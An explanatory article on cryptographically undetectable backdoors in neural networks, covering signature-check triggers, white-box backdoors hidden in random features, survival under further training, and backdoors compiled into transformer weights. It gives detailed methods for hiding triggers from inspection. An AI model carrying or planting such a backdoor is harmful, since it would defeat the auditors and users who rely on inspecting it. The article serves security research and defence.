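# Provably undetectable backdoors in neural networks and the claim that a model is clean

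## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to call a model clean?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberate modification that makes the model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and normally on all others. The trigger may be a sticker on a stop sign, an odd phrase in a film review, or a pattern in the last digits of a number. Whoever planted the backdoor keeps a backdoor key, the secret used to turn an ordinary input into a triggering one. Security researchers had studied such attacks for years before cryptographers proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, no feasible inspection can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

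Most of this work concerns neural networks, which are layered chains of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. To train a network, a program repeatedly runs it on many examples, measures the errors and adjusts the weights. Programs normally draw the starting weights at random because, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, training tends to get stuck otherwise. Two honest training runs on the same data will therefore usually end with different weights. An inspector has to compare a delivered model with the range of models that honest training could have produced, because there is no single correct list of weights to check it against.

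Training also takes computing power and expertise that many organisations lack, so they hand the job to someone else. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a training company, "Snoogle", to build a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and outputs approve or refuse. A dishonest Snoogle could build it so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the least significant digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval, and could then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank has the finished model but did not watch the training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face are in much the same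 position, because they must judge a stranger's model from its weights alone.

The natural way for the bank to check the model is to measure its accuracy on held-out data, meaning past applications that Snoogle never received. This is a good test of average performance on typical applications. But suppose only one in a billion applications triggers the backdoor by chance. A test on 10,000 held-out cases then has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing even one. If one did appear, it would add only one mistake to the 300 or so expected from a classifier with 97% accuracy and no backdoor. Snoogle chooses how rare the triggers are, so it could make them even rarer.

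### Three claims in one word

When Snoogle assures the bank that the model is clean, it may be claiming any of three things.

The strongest claim is that no input triggers bad behaviour in the model. Hardly any model can meet this standard, even if nobody has tampered with it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that looks the same to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining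 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence. An attacker can also change an input greatly and still get almost the same output from the model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example.

There is a geometric reason to expect the small-change kind. Lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), *Backdoors in ML Models*, apply Talagrand's inequality to inputs made of n random bits. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of all inputs, then the fraction of inputs within b bit-flips of some error is at least 1 − e^(−b²/n)/μ. With n = 10,000, an error rate of 1% and b = 300, the bound is more than 98%, so almost every input is within a 3% change of an error. The argument covers most inputs, not all, and it assumes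 independent bits, which photographs and loan applications do not have. Still, it suggests that a model with no bad inputs nearby would be very hard to build.

Fixed triggers that work on many inputs also arise without an attacker. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found at least one such "natural backdoor" in every one, 315 in total. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In one image network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent about 94% of test images to a single wrong class. In a model that rates film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attributed most of this to the composition of the training data. They could remove the weaknesses they studied by retraining,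 with a loss of less than two points of accuracy, so the behaviour claim may be attainable for a listed family of triggers, but it is much harder to make for all triggers. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), researchers have found similar accidental weaknesses in language models for program code.

A more modest claim is about origin: nobody planted anything in this model, and nobody holds a key to it. One part can be true without the other. Nobody planted "tomatoes", yet anyone with a copy of the model and a few sample reviews can search for it and use it as well as a saboteur would. Bogdanov and colleagues study deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every model in this class, even an honestly trained one, has pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs that no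 efficient algorithm can find. For an honestly trained model of this class, the behaviour claim is false because the dangerous inputs exist, but the origin claim is true because nobody has them. A dishonest trainer can build a model of the same class and keep a key to it.

The narrowest claim is that a single input, such as one application to a bank, is not a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) built the theory in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* around this claim because, they explain, the 2022 results rule out reliably flagging a backdoored model without being given a particular input. The claim is useful because it is true of nearly every input a backdoored model will process. A bank that could check each application as it arrived, and verify that it was not a trigger, would not need to know where its classifier came from.

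If the behaviour claim holds, the input claim holds for every input and no key can work. The behaviour claim does not follow from an honest origin or from harmless results on particular inputs. An honestly trained model can still have an accidental trigger that harms the bank, and a thousand harmless applications are weak evidence about the next one. When cryptographers call a model clean, they are usually describing its origin, meaning that the stated training procedure produced it and no one planted a backdoor.

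### What a feasible test can tell apart

Proofs about inspection need a precise meaning for "cannot tell the difference". Take two dice, a fair one and one loaded to show a six one time in five instead of one in six. A tester gets one of them and must say which. If the tester rolls once and answers "loaded" on a six, the answer is "loaded" 20% of the time for the loaded die and 16.7% of the time for the fair one. The gap between these probabilities, 0.033, is the tester's advantage. Rolling a thousand times and answering "loaded" at 184 sixes or more raises it to about 0.8. In general, for a test A that outputs 1 or 0, and for samples Z that come from either of two distributions P and Q, the advantage is

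|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

Enough rolls will always reveal that a die is loaded. But cryptographers can construct pairs of distributions that differ, even though no tester with a realistic amount of time can do noticeably better than guessing which is which. To make this precise, they use a security parameter n, roughly the size of the secret in bits. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For n = 256, a test taking n³ steps needs about 17 million, which a laptop can do in an instant, but no conceivable machine could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets. An advantage is negligible if, for large enough n, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. The definition is this strict because an efficient tester can repeat its test on fresh samples, and an advantage of 1/n would become obvious after enough repetitions,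 as it did with the die. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient test has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart.

Nobody knows how to prove such statements without cryptographic assumptions, which are unproved but well-tested beliefs that certain problems have no efficient solution. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but if the primes are a few hundred digits long, no known method on an ordinary computer can recover them from the product in reasonable time. The 2022 paper relies in part on the difficulty of finding unusually short steps between points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Bogdanov and colleagues note that assumptions of this family were scrutinized extensively when standards bodies chose encryption meant to survive quantum computers. The proofs show that anyone with an efficient test for the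 backdoor could turn it into an efficient solver for the lattice problem. If somebody finds such a solver, the guarantee no longer holds.

### The formal definitions

Goldwasser and colleagues start from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h with outputs +1 and −1. A backdoor relative to Train is a pair of efficient algorithms:

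- **Backdoor** takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a fixed small distance γ of x, such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

In the loan story, Snoogle runs Backdoor in place of Train, delivers h̃ and keeps bk. Activate is the profile-cleaning service.

A backdoor need not be hidden. It is undetectable if the models that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train returns, whatever the data distribution. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Black-box undetectability covers efficient testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs, and the 2022 paper achieves it for any model using digital signatures. White-box undetectability covers efficient testers who have the model's full description, including every weight.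 Here the two terms describe the tester's access, whereas in much of the older literature on attacks they describe the attacker's. For their class of networks, Bogdanov and colleagues have since also proved statistical undetectability, which holds even against testers with unlimited computing power, up to a small stated advantage.

Measuring accuracy on held-out data is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must have nearly the same accuracy as its clean counterpart. The attacker doesn't need a separate step to preserve accuracy.

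The condition is relative to Train, though, so using it requires specifying what honest training would have produced. This is easy for the simple networks in the 2022 paper, because their random weights come from a known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues work with already trained image classifiers, for which there is no agreed distribution of clean weights. They instead use what they call functional cleanliness, under which a classifier is clean if it does its intended task and is not susceptible to an attacker-planted trigger. This standard borrows from both the behaviour claim and the origin claim, and how much their proof shows depends partly on whether it is the right one.

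Undetectability does not cover what happens once the key is in use. For example, several of Snoogle's customers might compare their applications before and after cleaning to work out how to clean a new one. Non-replicability is the property that they cannot do this. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two attackers who each try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The first has the model and may also request triggered versions of many inputs of its choice, but may not submit any of those triggered versions in its pair. The second has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, some efficient attacker of the second kind succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference.

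The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues omit this comparison and require only that finding a triggered input without the key be hard. But a model with ordinary adversarial examples would fail that shorter definition whatever its backdoor, since anyone can find those examples without help. Non-replicability is also independent of how well the backdoor is hidden. One of the white-box constructions of 2022 triggers an input x by adding the key to it, so anyone who sees a single input before and after triggering can recover the key by subtraction.

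### Why a planted trigger is not just another adversarial example

Under the formal definition, a triggered input is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most models already have many of these, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anybody can exploit a natural adversarial example, while exploiting a planted one requires the key. The planted change can also be much smaller. With d input coordinates, the geometric argument suggests natural changes of size about √d, while their constructions need only about d^ε for a small constant ε. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 against 10 when d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4. A guarantee about the training method doesn't help either. Even if Train never produced a model with adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could deliver one that looks exactly like Train's output and in which every input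 has a triggered neighbour. This is an obstacle for any existing or future method of certifying from the delivered model that it is robust.

The key-holder's power may not be exclusive. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether an attacker without the key could do as well as the key-holder. Four years later, Bogdanov and colleagues defined the strength of a backdoor as a ratio that exceeds 1 only when the key lets its holder do something no efficient outsider can match. They report that one of the two white-box constructions of 2022, the one built on cosine networks, scores below 1, which means an outsider can efficiently do better than the key-holder. The backdoor in that construction is undetectable, but an attacker would have little reason to want the key. A backdoor is worrying only if it is both hidden and stronger than the attacks available without the key.

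### Attack and defence before 2022

Until then, researchers had argued about detection by trying things out. Early attackers stamped a fixed patch on some training images and relabelled them. Defenders answered with Neural Cleanse, a tool that searches, class by class, for the smallest change that pushes inputs into that class and raises an alarm if one class needs suspiciously little. Attackers moved to triggers spread over the whole image, such as slight warping, which that search can miss. Defenders then ran the search on the network's internal representations. Goldwasser and colleagues call these exchanges "cat-and-mouse games", and cite a 2021 paper by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin whose claim to leave no artefacts in the network meant, in practice, that existing defences had failed to find any. (They add that some of those backdoors may well be undetectable in the formal sense. Nobody had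 a way to show it.)

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the field reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that worked but had no theory of why. A proof of undetectability covers every efficient test, including tests that do not exist yet, which no list of defeated scanners can do. The 2022 proofs rely on unproved assumptions and, for white-box inspection, apply only to very simple networks. Most attack papers offer no such proof. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) still described experiments against existing defences as the usual way of establishing that a backdoor is undetectable.

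## How can a backdoor escape every test that only queries the model?

Suppose the bank can submit as many real or invented applications as it likes to Snoogle's classifier and read the answers, but never looks inside. Snoogle then needs a trigger that testers won't hit by chance and can't find by searching. The first requirement is easier to meet. Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple trigger that depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. Snoogle divides an input's numbers into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one per group. A small circuit beside the classifier counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks that the count is odd or even as the group's secret bit specifies. If every group matches, the circuit overrides the classifier and returns an answer set by the sign of one designated number. Otherwise, it leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

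An input chosen without knowledge of the secret string matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for n = 100. Snoogle can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, plus the designated one. But anyone who reads the circuit can copy the string, and a customer who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out, because those inputs all share the same pattern of odd and even counts. Snoogle therefore needs a check that is hard to pass even for someone who knows how it works.

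### Digital signatures

Digital signatures have provided such a check since the 1980s. A digital signature is a string of bits that accompanies a message and shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved exactly that message. Software companies sign their updates so that a computer can refuse a forged one. A signature scheme has three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a random pair of keys: a signing key sk, which the owner keeps secret, and a verification key vk, which anyone may know. Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ. Verify takes vk, m and σ, and accepts or rejects.

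The security definition is a game in which a forger receives vk and may request signatures on any number of messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The forger wins if it outputs a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that is not among the pairs it received. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that a new valid signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery.

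According to Quanta Magazine, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues published the first signature scheme with a rigorous security proof in 1988, long before she worked on backdoors. Cryptographers then showed that strongly unforgeable signatures exist if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it. Multiplying two large primes, the example in the previous section, is a candidate.

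### The construction and its proof

Take any trained model h whose input is a string of bits. Goldwasser and colleagues read the input as three parts: a main part w, a single bit y, and a block σ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

h̃ contains the verification key, and Snoogle keeps the signing key as the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor on an input, Snoogle sets y to choose the answer, signs (w, y), and writes the signature into the last block. If the signature has n bits, at most n + 1 bits of the input change. If the input consists of ordinary numbers, the sign or last digits of each number can carry these bits.

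An efficient test that only submits inputs and reads answers gets the same answers from h and h̃ until it submits an input carrying a valid signature. Its advantage in telling the models apart is therefore at most the probability that it ever submits such an input. If that probability were not negligible, a forger with only vk could train h, attach the verification routine, run the test on the result, and apply Verify to each query. With non-negligible probability, some query would pass, and the forger would have a valid signature without ever having requested one. That would break the signature scheme, so the test's advantage must be negligible.

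It follows that if one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. This includes procedures designed to resist adversarial examples. Snoogle needs only a finished model to attach the check to, not the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption. Nearly all of cryptography depends on them, so anyone who doubts that they exist must also doubt that encryption and online banking can be secure.

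The proof also covers clever searches. A scanner like Neural Cleanse can find natural weaknesses in h but not the planted trigger, because any efficient search that reached a triggered input would have to forge a signature.

"Negligible" describes what happens as keys grow, so an actual number requires a particular scheme. Designers commonly aim for 128-bit security, meaning roughly that an attacker who makes t attempts succeeds with probability about t/2¹²⁸. Suppose the bank sends 10¹² queries a second for 10¹⁰ years, which is most of the age of the universe. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁹ attempts against 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, a success probability of about one in a billion. (The rating reflects the best attacks anyone knows of, and a better one would lower it.)

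A signature of several hundred bits does not fit in a form with five short fields, so the loan example works only if the bank's real inputs are much longer. Pictures can hold one. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the attack for image classifiers and hid the message and signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people cannot see the change. A 512-bit Ed25519 signature fits in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 colour values. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme meant to survive quantum computers, is about 19,000 bits and does not fit, so they used Dilithium2 only on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

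Their triggers worked almost every time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the clean network's accuracy was 92.26%. The backdoored network's accuracy was 92.29% with the signature in the wrong place in the picture and 0.80% with it in the right place. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, accuracy was 80.11% for both the clean network and the backdoored one with a misplaced signature, and 1.03% for the backdoored one with a correct signature.

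Ngo and colleagues also found that extracting and checking the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the network needed to classify the picture. The ratio fell for larger networks, and the researchers expect faster decoding to help. The formal definition gives the tester only the model's answers, but a real customer can also time them. Since the routine has to look for a signature in every picture, a customer who knows how fast such a network should run might well become suspicious.

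The signature check can be separate code placed beside the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can also be built into the network, because layers of threshold units (units that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches some value and 0 otherwise) can compute any logical circuit. A long computation would normally need many layers, so the signer includes a complete record of the verification computation in the signature. The network can then check in parallel that each step follows from earlier ones, and confirm that all the steps pass. This adds at most a constant number of layers, however deep the original network, but it makes the signature longer and so requires a larger change to the input. With certain lattice-based signatures, a backdoored version of a network of depth d has depth max(d, 4).

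### What a reader of the weights learns

The construction hides the trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to disguise the verification routine from someone who inspects the model. Michael Kim, one of them, told Quanta Magazine that the routine might simply be a few lines of Python attached to the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes the verification logic as easy to discover once an inspector has the weights. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable. Hiding it from someone who reads every weight takes a different construction.

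But finding the check does not let anyone trigger it. Signatures are unforgeable even to someone who has the verification key, so an inspector with the complete description of h̃ still can't forge one. Without the signing key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which h̃ and h differ.

A bank that inspected its classifier could therefore know that something was there and still be unable to demonstrate its effect. In the plain version, the bank could see from the circuit that a valid signature on the rest of the application decides the outcome, but it could not produce an application that triggered this rule. If it complained, Snoogle could ask it to name one applicant whom the classifier had treated wrongly. Snoogle could also make the rule hard to read. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, another of the 2022 authors, said that obfuscation, which rewrites a program into unintelligible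 code with the same behaviour, might one day conceal the check. The result might still look suspicious, but the trainer would have plausible deniability.

The bank can still delete a routine it has found. It can also use the verification key, without the secret key, to check any application for a valid signature, including those in its archive. Even a bank that hasn't found the routine can block it if it knows where signatures would sit. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the last coordinates of every input with zeros or random values. This assumes that Snoogle used those coordinates and that the classifier doesn't need them.

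In language models, too, an inspector may be able to find a backdoor without being able to demonstrate it. People who test these models for hidden behaviour mostly try prompts and see what comes out. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to create backdoors that no efficient adversary can elicit, even with full access to the weights. These backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector may be able to recognise that a model contains unusual machinery, but the cryptography still makes it infeasible to trigger the hidden behaviour. Testers who fail to draw out anything bad from such a model have therefore learned almost nothing about what the key-holder can do with it.

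### Customers who compare notes

A few triggered inputs revealed the secret behind the odd-and-even check, but with signatures, Snoogle can sell its profile-cleaning service to thousands of customers without any of them learning to do it themselves. Each signature covers the rest of the application, so it fails on another customer's form, or on the same customer's form if the income changes. Someone could resubmit an identical signed application, but that only copies a trigger Snoogle already sold.

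The proof has to establish a little more than this, because non-replicability requires that an attacker given triggered inputs be no better at finding a pair of nearby inputs with different answers than one who has only the model. Goldwasser and colleagues first show that the attacker with triggered inputs can't produce a new one, since that would be a forgery. This step needs strong unforgeability, because if customers could turn one valid signature on their application into a second one, they would have a new triggered input without Snoogle's help.

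So any pair found by the attacker with triggered inputs must be a natural adversarial example, made of ordinary inputs on which h itself gives different answers. The attacker without triggered inputs can find such pairs too. It generates its own pair of keys, puts the new verification key into its copy of the model, and runs the first attacker's method on that copy. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, the attacker signs one with its own signing key. The new keys have the same distribution as the originals, so the method succeeds as often as before. Whether the resulting pair works depends on h and not on either key, so it works on the original model as well. The triggered inputs therefore don't help the first attacker find anything that the second couldn't find without them.

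The guarantee holds only if Snoogle keeps the signing key sk secret, because anyone who has it can trigger the backdoor on any input. It also requires that nobody alter the check, since a competitor who can edit the model can put its own key there, as the simulating attacker does.

### Further training

A cautious client might train the delivered model a little more on its own data, hoping to disturb anything hidden in it. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If a slight change to a weight wouldn't affect the error, gradient descent leaves that weight as it is.

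Most natural versions of the signature check are made of such weights. The client has no valid signature to include in its training data, so the check rejects every example. If the check ends in a threshold unit or a ReLU (which outputs zero for every negative input), slightly changing the check's weights generally leaves the output at "reject". The error stays the same, so training doesn't change those weights. The rest of the classifier keeps learning from the client's data, and the backdoor survives.

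Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function on every input and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever measure of error the client uses. The new network is one layer deeper and larger by only a constant factor. It consists of three copies of the original side by side and a final unit that outputs 1 if their outputs sum to at least 3/2.

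Since the copies agree, the sum is always 0 or 3. Changing a single weight inside one copy, by any amount, can change only that copy's output, so the sum becomes 1 or 2 at worst and stays on the same side of 3/2. The final unit's threshold can also move anywhere between 0 and 3, and any one of the coefficients that multiply the three outputs can move from 1 to anything above −1/2, without affecting the result. The derivative of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so a gradient step leaves the weights unchanged.

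The theorem is weaker for networks in use than it sounds. It concerns networks of threshold units, in which a slight change to one weight usually has no effect anyway, except when some unit is exactly at its threshold. The three copies handle those exceptions. Networks that people train by gradient descent use other kinds of unit because the gradient of a threshold unit is zero almost everywhere. The argument also covers changes to only one weight at a time, so it doesn't apply to a client who adds random noise to all the weights or removes some of them. And a client would surely notice if a model learned nothing from further training. A more realistic worry is that training leaves only the signature check unchanged, because the rest of the model could still learn.

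A backdoor that survives gradient descent may still be removable. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson stresses that a backdoor can be undetectable without being unremovable. He imagines a model that wraps itself in code that checks its output for anything resembling a backdoored command.

### Watermarks, access control and tracing

The owner of a model can use the same techniques for protection. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), by Adi and colleagues, turned backdoors into watermarks that let an owner prove a suspicious service is running a stolen copy. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs and later submits those inputs to the service. The watermark combines a backdoor with commitments, a cryptographic tool for fixing a value in advance without revealing it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that other researchers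 have since attacked these schemes. In 2020, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used signatures to defend against adversarial examples. They built a learning task in which each input carries a signature that the classifier verifies, so adversarial examples may exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

Ngo and colleagues argue that watermarks trained into the weights can harm accuracy and fade under further training. They instead put a signature check beside the network and tried it for three purposes. For watermarking, they took 100 images of handwritten digits, which are unrelated to the network's task, and used a secret key to assign each one an arbitrary label. The model returns those labels only to an auditor who has the matching signatures. For authentication, the network gives its real answers only to users with a valid key and returns garbage to everyone else. For tracing leaks,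 they simulated 100 customers, each with a copy of the model that has its own labels for the same digits. The owner can trace a leaked copy to a customer by checking whose labels it returns.

Accuracy in their experiments, with the figure for CIFAR-10 before the one for ImageNet, was as follows:

| Use | Test images | With the right key or labels | With the wrong ones or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100 digits | 100% / 100% | 14% / 0% |
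| Authentication | ordinary test set | 92.26% / 80.11% | 9.91% / 0.09% |
| Tracing | 100 digits | 100% / 100% | 10.04% / 0.10% on average |

The wrong answers are about as accurate as random guesses among ten classes for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. In the tracing test, no copy matched more than 23% of another customer's labels on CIFAR-10 or 2% on ImageNet, so 100 images were plenty to tell the customers apart.

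The guarantees are narrower than they appear from the figures. Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier, but they assume that the verification routine stays in place. They state that their schemes require opponents to have only black-box access. But the thief in their watermarking scenario has stolen the model through malware or with an insider's help, so presumably has the files and could find and delete the routine. Distillation, which means training a new network to imitate the old one's answers, also bypasses the watermark, and they propose query limits or authentication to prevent it. Their authentication scheme has users send their secret signing key with each query, which gives up a main advantage of signatures, that the secret never has to leave its owner.

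If owners routinely built signature checks into their models for legitimate reasons, an inspector who found one would no longer have good evidence of sabotage. The inspector could see that the model treats signed inputs differently, but not which inputs the key-holder intends to sign.

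## How can a backdoor escape someone who reads every weight?

An inspector can spot the signature check because honest training would never produce a verification routine. To escape an inspector who reads every weight, a backdoor must consist entirely of numbers that honest training could have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide one in the numbers that a trainer draws at random.

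### A secret in the random draw

Some models are trained in two steps. The trainer first draws many random features, which are simple functions that each turn an input into one number. It then keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights that combine their values into a score, whose sign is the answer. In the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, a malicious trainer called Snoogle changes the first step. It draws the features from a different distribution, whose samples no efficient test can distinguish from honest ones. The distribution also gives Snoogle a secret that can switch all the features together. Snoogle does everything else exactly as the client asked.

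The hard part is finding the second distribution. Once that is done, the proof that the finished model is white-box undetectable is short. Suppose an inspector had an efficient test that separated backdoored models from clean ones. Anyone with a batch of features of unknown origin could then train a model on them in the usual way and run the test on it to find out which distribution the features came from. If nobody can do that efficiently, the inspector's test can't exist.

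### Flipping every cosine at once

Their main example uses Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, a family of methods that classify an input by its similarity to known examples. For an input x made of d numbers, the classifier is

h(x) = sgn( w₁·cos(2π(⟨g₁, x⟩ + b₁)) + … + w_m·cos(2π(⟨g_m, x⟩ + b_m)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of d numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of gᵢ and x. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of m cosine units. The trainer keeps the incoming weights gᵢ as drawn and learns only the weights wᵢ.

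Adding a whole number to t leaves cos(2πt) unchanged, and adding a half reverses its sign, so adding any half-integer (a whole number plus a half), such as 3.5 or −1.5, reverses the sign too. Suppose Snoogle has a vector bk for which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is a half-integer for every i. Adding bk to x reverses the sign of every feature, and therefore of the score.

In a network with two features weighted 0.6 and 0.8, an application that puts 0.60 and 0.80 inside the two cosines gives feature values of −0.809 and 0.309. The score is −0.238, so the bank refuses the loan. If the key adds 3.5 to the first number and −1.5 to the second, they become 4.10 and −0.70. The feature values are then 0.809 and −0.309, and the score is 0.238, so the bank approves the loan.

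An honest network would almost certainly have no vector of modest size that does this. The products of a randomly chosen vector with the gᵢ have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the method uses more features than the input has numbers, so there are more conditions to satisfy than numbers to adjust. Snoogle therefore chooses bk first and draws the gᵢ to fit it. A crude way to do this is to draw each gᵢ honestly and redraw it until ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is close to a half-integer, as Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) did in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. With a tolerance of 0.01 on either side, about one draw in fifty is kept.

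The products only need to be close to half-integers. If each is within d⁻ᵇ of one, the errors change the score by at most about √m · d⁻ᵇ. Snoogle chooses b large enough to make this change smaller than the score itself. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the trained classifier never gives a valid input a score extremely close to zero. If some inputs do get such scores, the guarantee still covers the others, and standard techniques for finding adversarial examples can change the classification of those near the boundary.

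### Why the draw looks honest

Each gᵢ is a point in d-dimensional space. Honestly sampled points form a round cloud, while Snoogle's lie in thin parallel sheets perpendicular to the key, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length 20, the sheets are 1/20 apart in a cloud whose standard deviation is 1 in every direction. Anyone who has the key can see the sheets by computing ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ for each i. Without the key, a reader has to find the right direction among an enormous number, and projecting the points onto a direction even a few degrees off gives what looks like an ordinary bell curve.

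The belief that no efficient method can find the direction rests on the difficulty of Learning With Errors, a problem Regev introduced in 2005. A solver receives many equations about a secret list of numbers. Each equation is slightly wrong and gives only a remainder after division. The solver could recover the secret by ordinary algebra if the equations had no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method that works when they do.

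Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang (2021) devised a version with continuous numbers, called Continuous Learning With Errors. The solver receives pairs (y, z), where y is a list of standard normal numbers, and must tell which of two cases holds:

- z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y.
- z is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ + e, where s is a secret vector and e is a small random error.

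Suppose we keep only the pairs whose z is close to 1/2, then discard z. The remaining y are ordinary normal vectors in the first case and pancakes with key s in the second, so a test that recognised pancakes would solve the problem.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for the continuous version of Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two lattice problems. One is to decide whether the shortest distance between two points of a lattice is below a given length or above it by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. The other is to find a full set of independent steps between lattice points that are all within such a factor of the shortest possible. The solver would only have to work on typical, randomly drawn pairs, but the algorithm would work on every lattice. The continuous problem is therefore hard if either lattice problem is hard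 for quantum computers on some lattices, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one is. Collins and colleagues point to a later proof that derives the continuous problem's hardness directly from ordinary Learning With Errors, without a quantum step.

To keep the change to the input small, Snoogle draws pancake vectors with only k entries, scatters them over k secret positions in a list of d, and fills the other positions with honest normal numbers. The key is zero except in the k secret positions. If the short vectors had been honest, the long lists would be honest too, so telling the long lists from honest ones is no easier than telling the short vectors from honest ones.

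### The theorem and its numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under the lattice assumption, this construction gives a white-box undetectable backdoor for any data distribution and any constant c. Triggering it changes at most d^(1/c) of the input's d coordinates and moves the input a distance of 2·d^(1/(2c)). For an input of a million numbers, that means changing at most 1,000 of them and moving a distance of about 63 when c = 2, or changing at most 100 and moving a distance of 20 when c = 3.

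The theorem allows any constant c, but a real attacker could not choose c freely. The key occupies only k dimensions, so the lattice problem that protects it also has about k dimensions, and lattice problems get easier as the dimension falls. The theorem describes behavior as inputs grow, and does not guarantee that a key with 100 entries is safe. A move of length 2√k spread over k coordinates changes each one by about 2, which would be large for a pixel value scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

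### An honest run with loaded dice

Snoogle uses the client's data and follows the client's algorithm exactly, but tampers with the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who demands a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Snoogle could truthfully supply one for a backdoored model. The client could also ask for all the random numbers, but the guarantee of undetectability holds even against an inspector who has them. A proof of honest training therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor unless the client also certifies that the randomness was genuine.

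A robust training method for the second step doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for any efficient way of learning the weights wᵢ, including methods that certify robustness. A certificate for the final layer covers only limited changes to the features, and the key flips the sign of every feature value.

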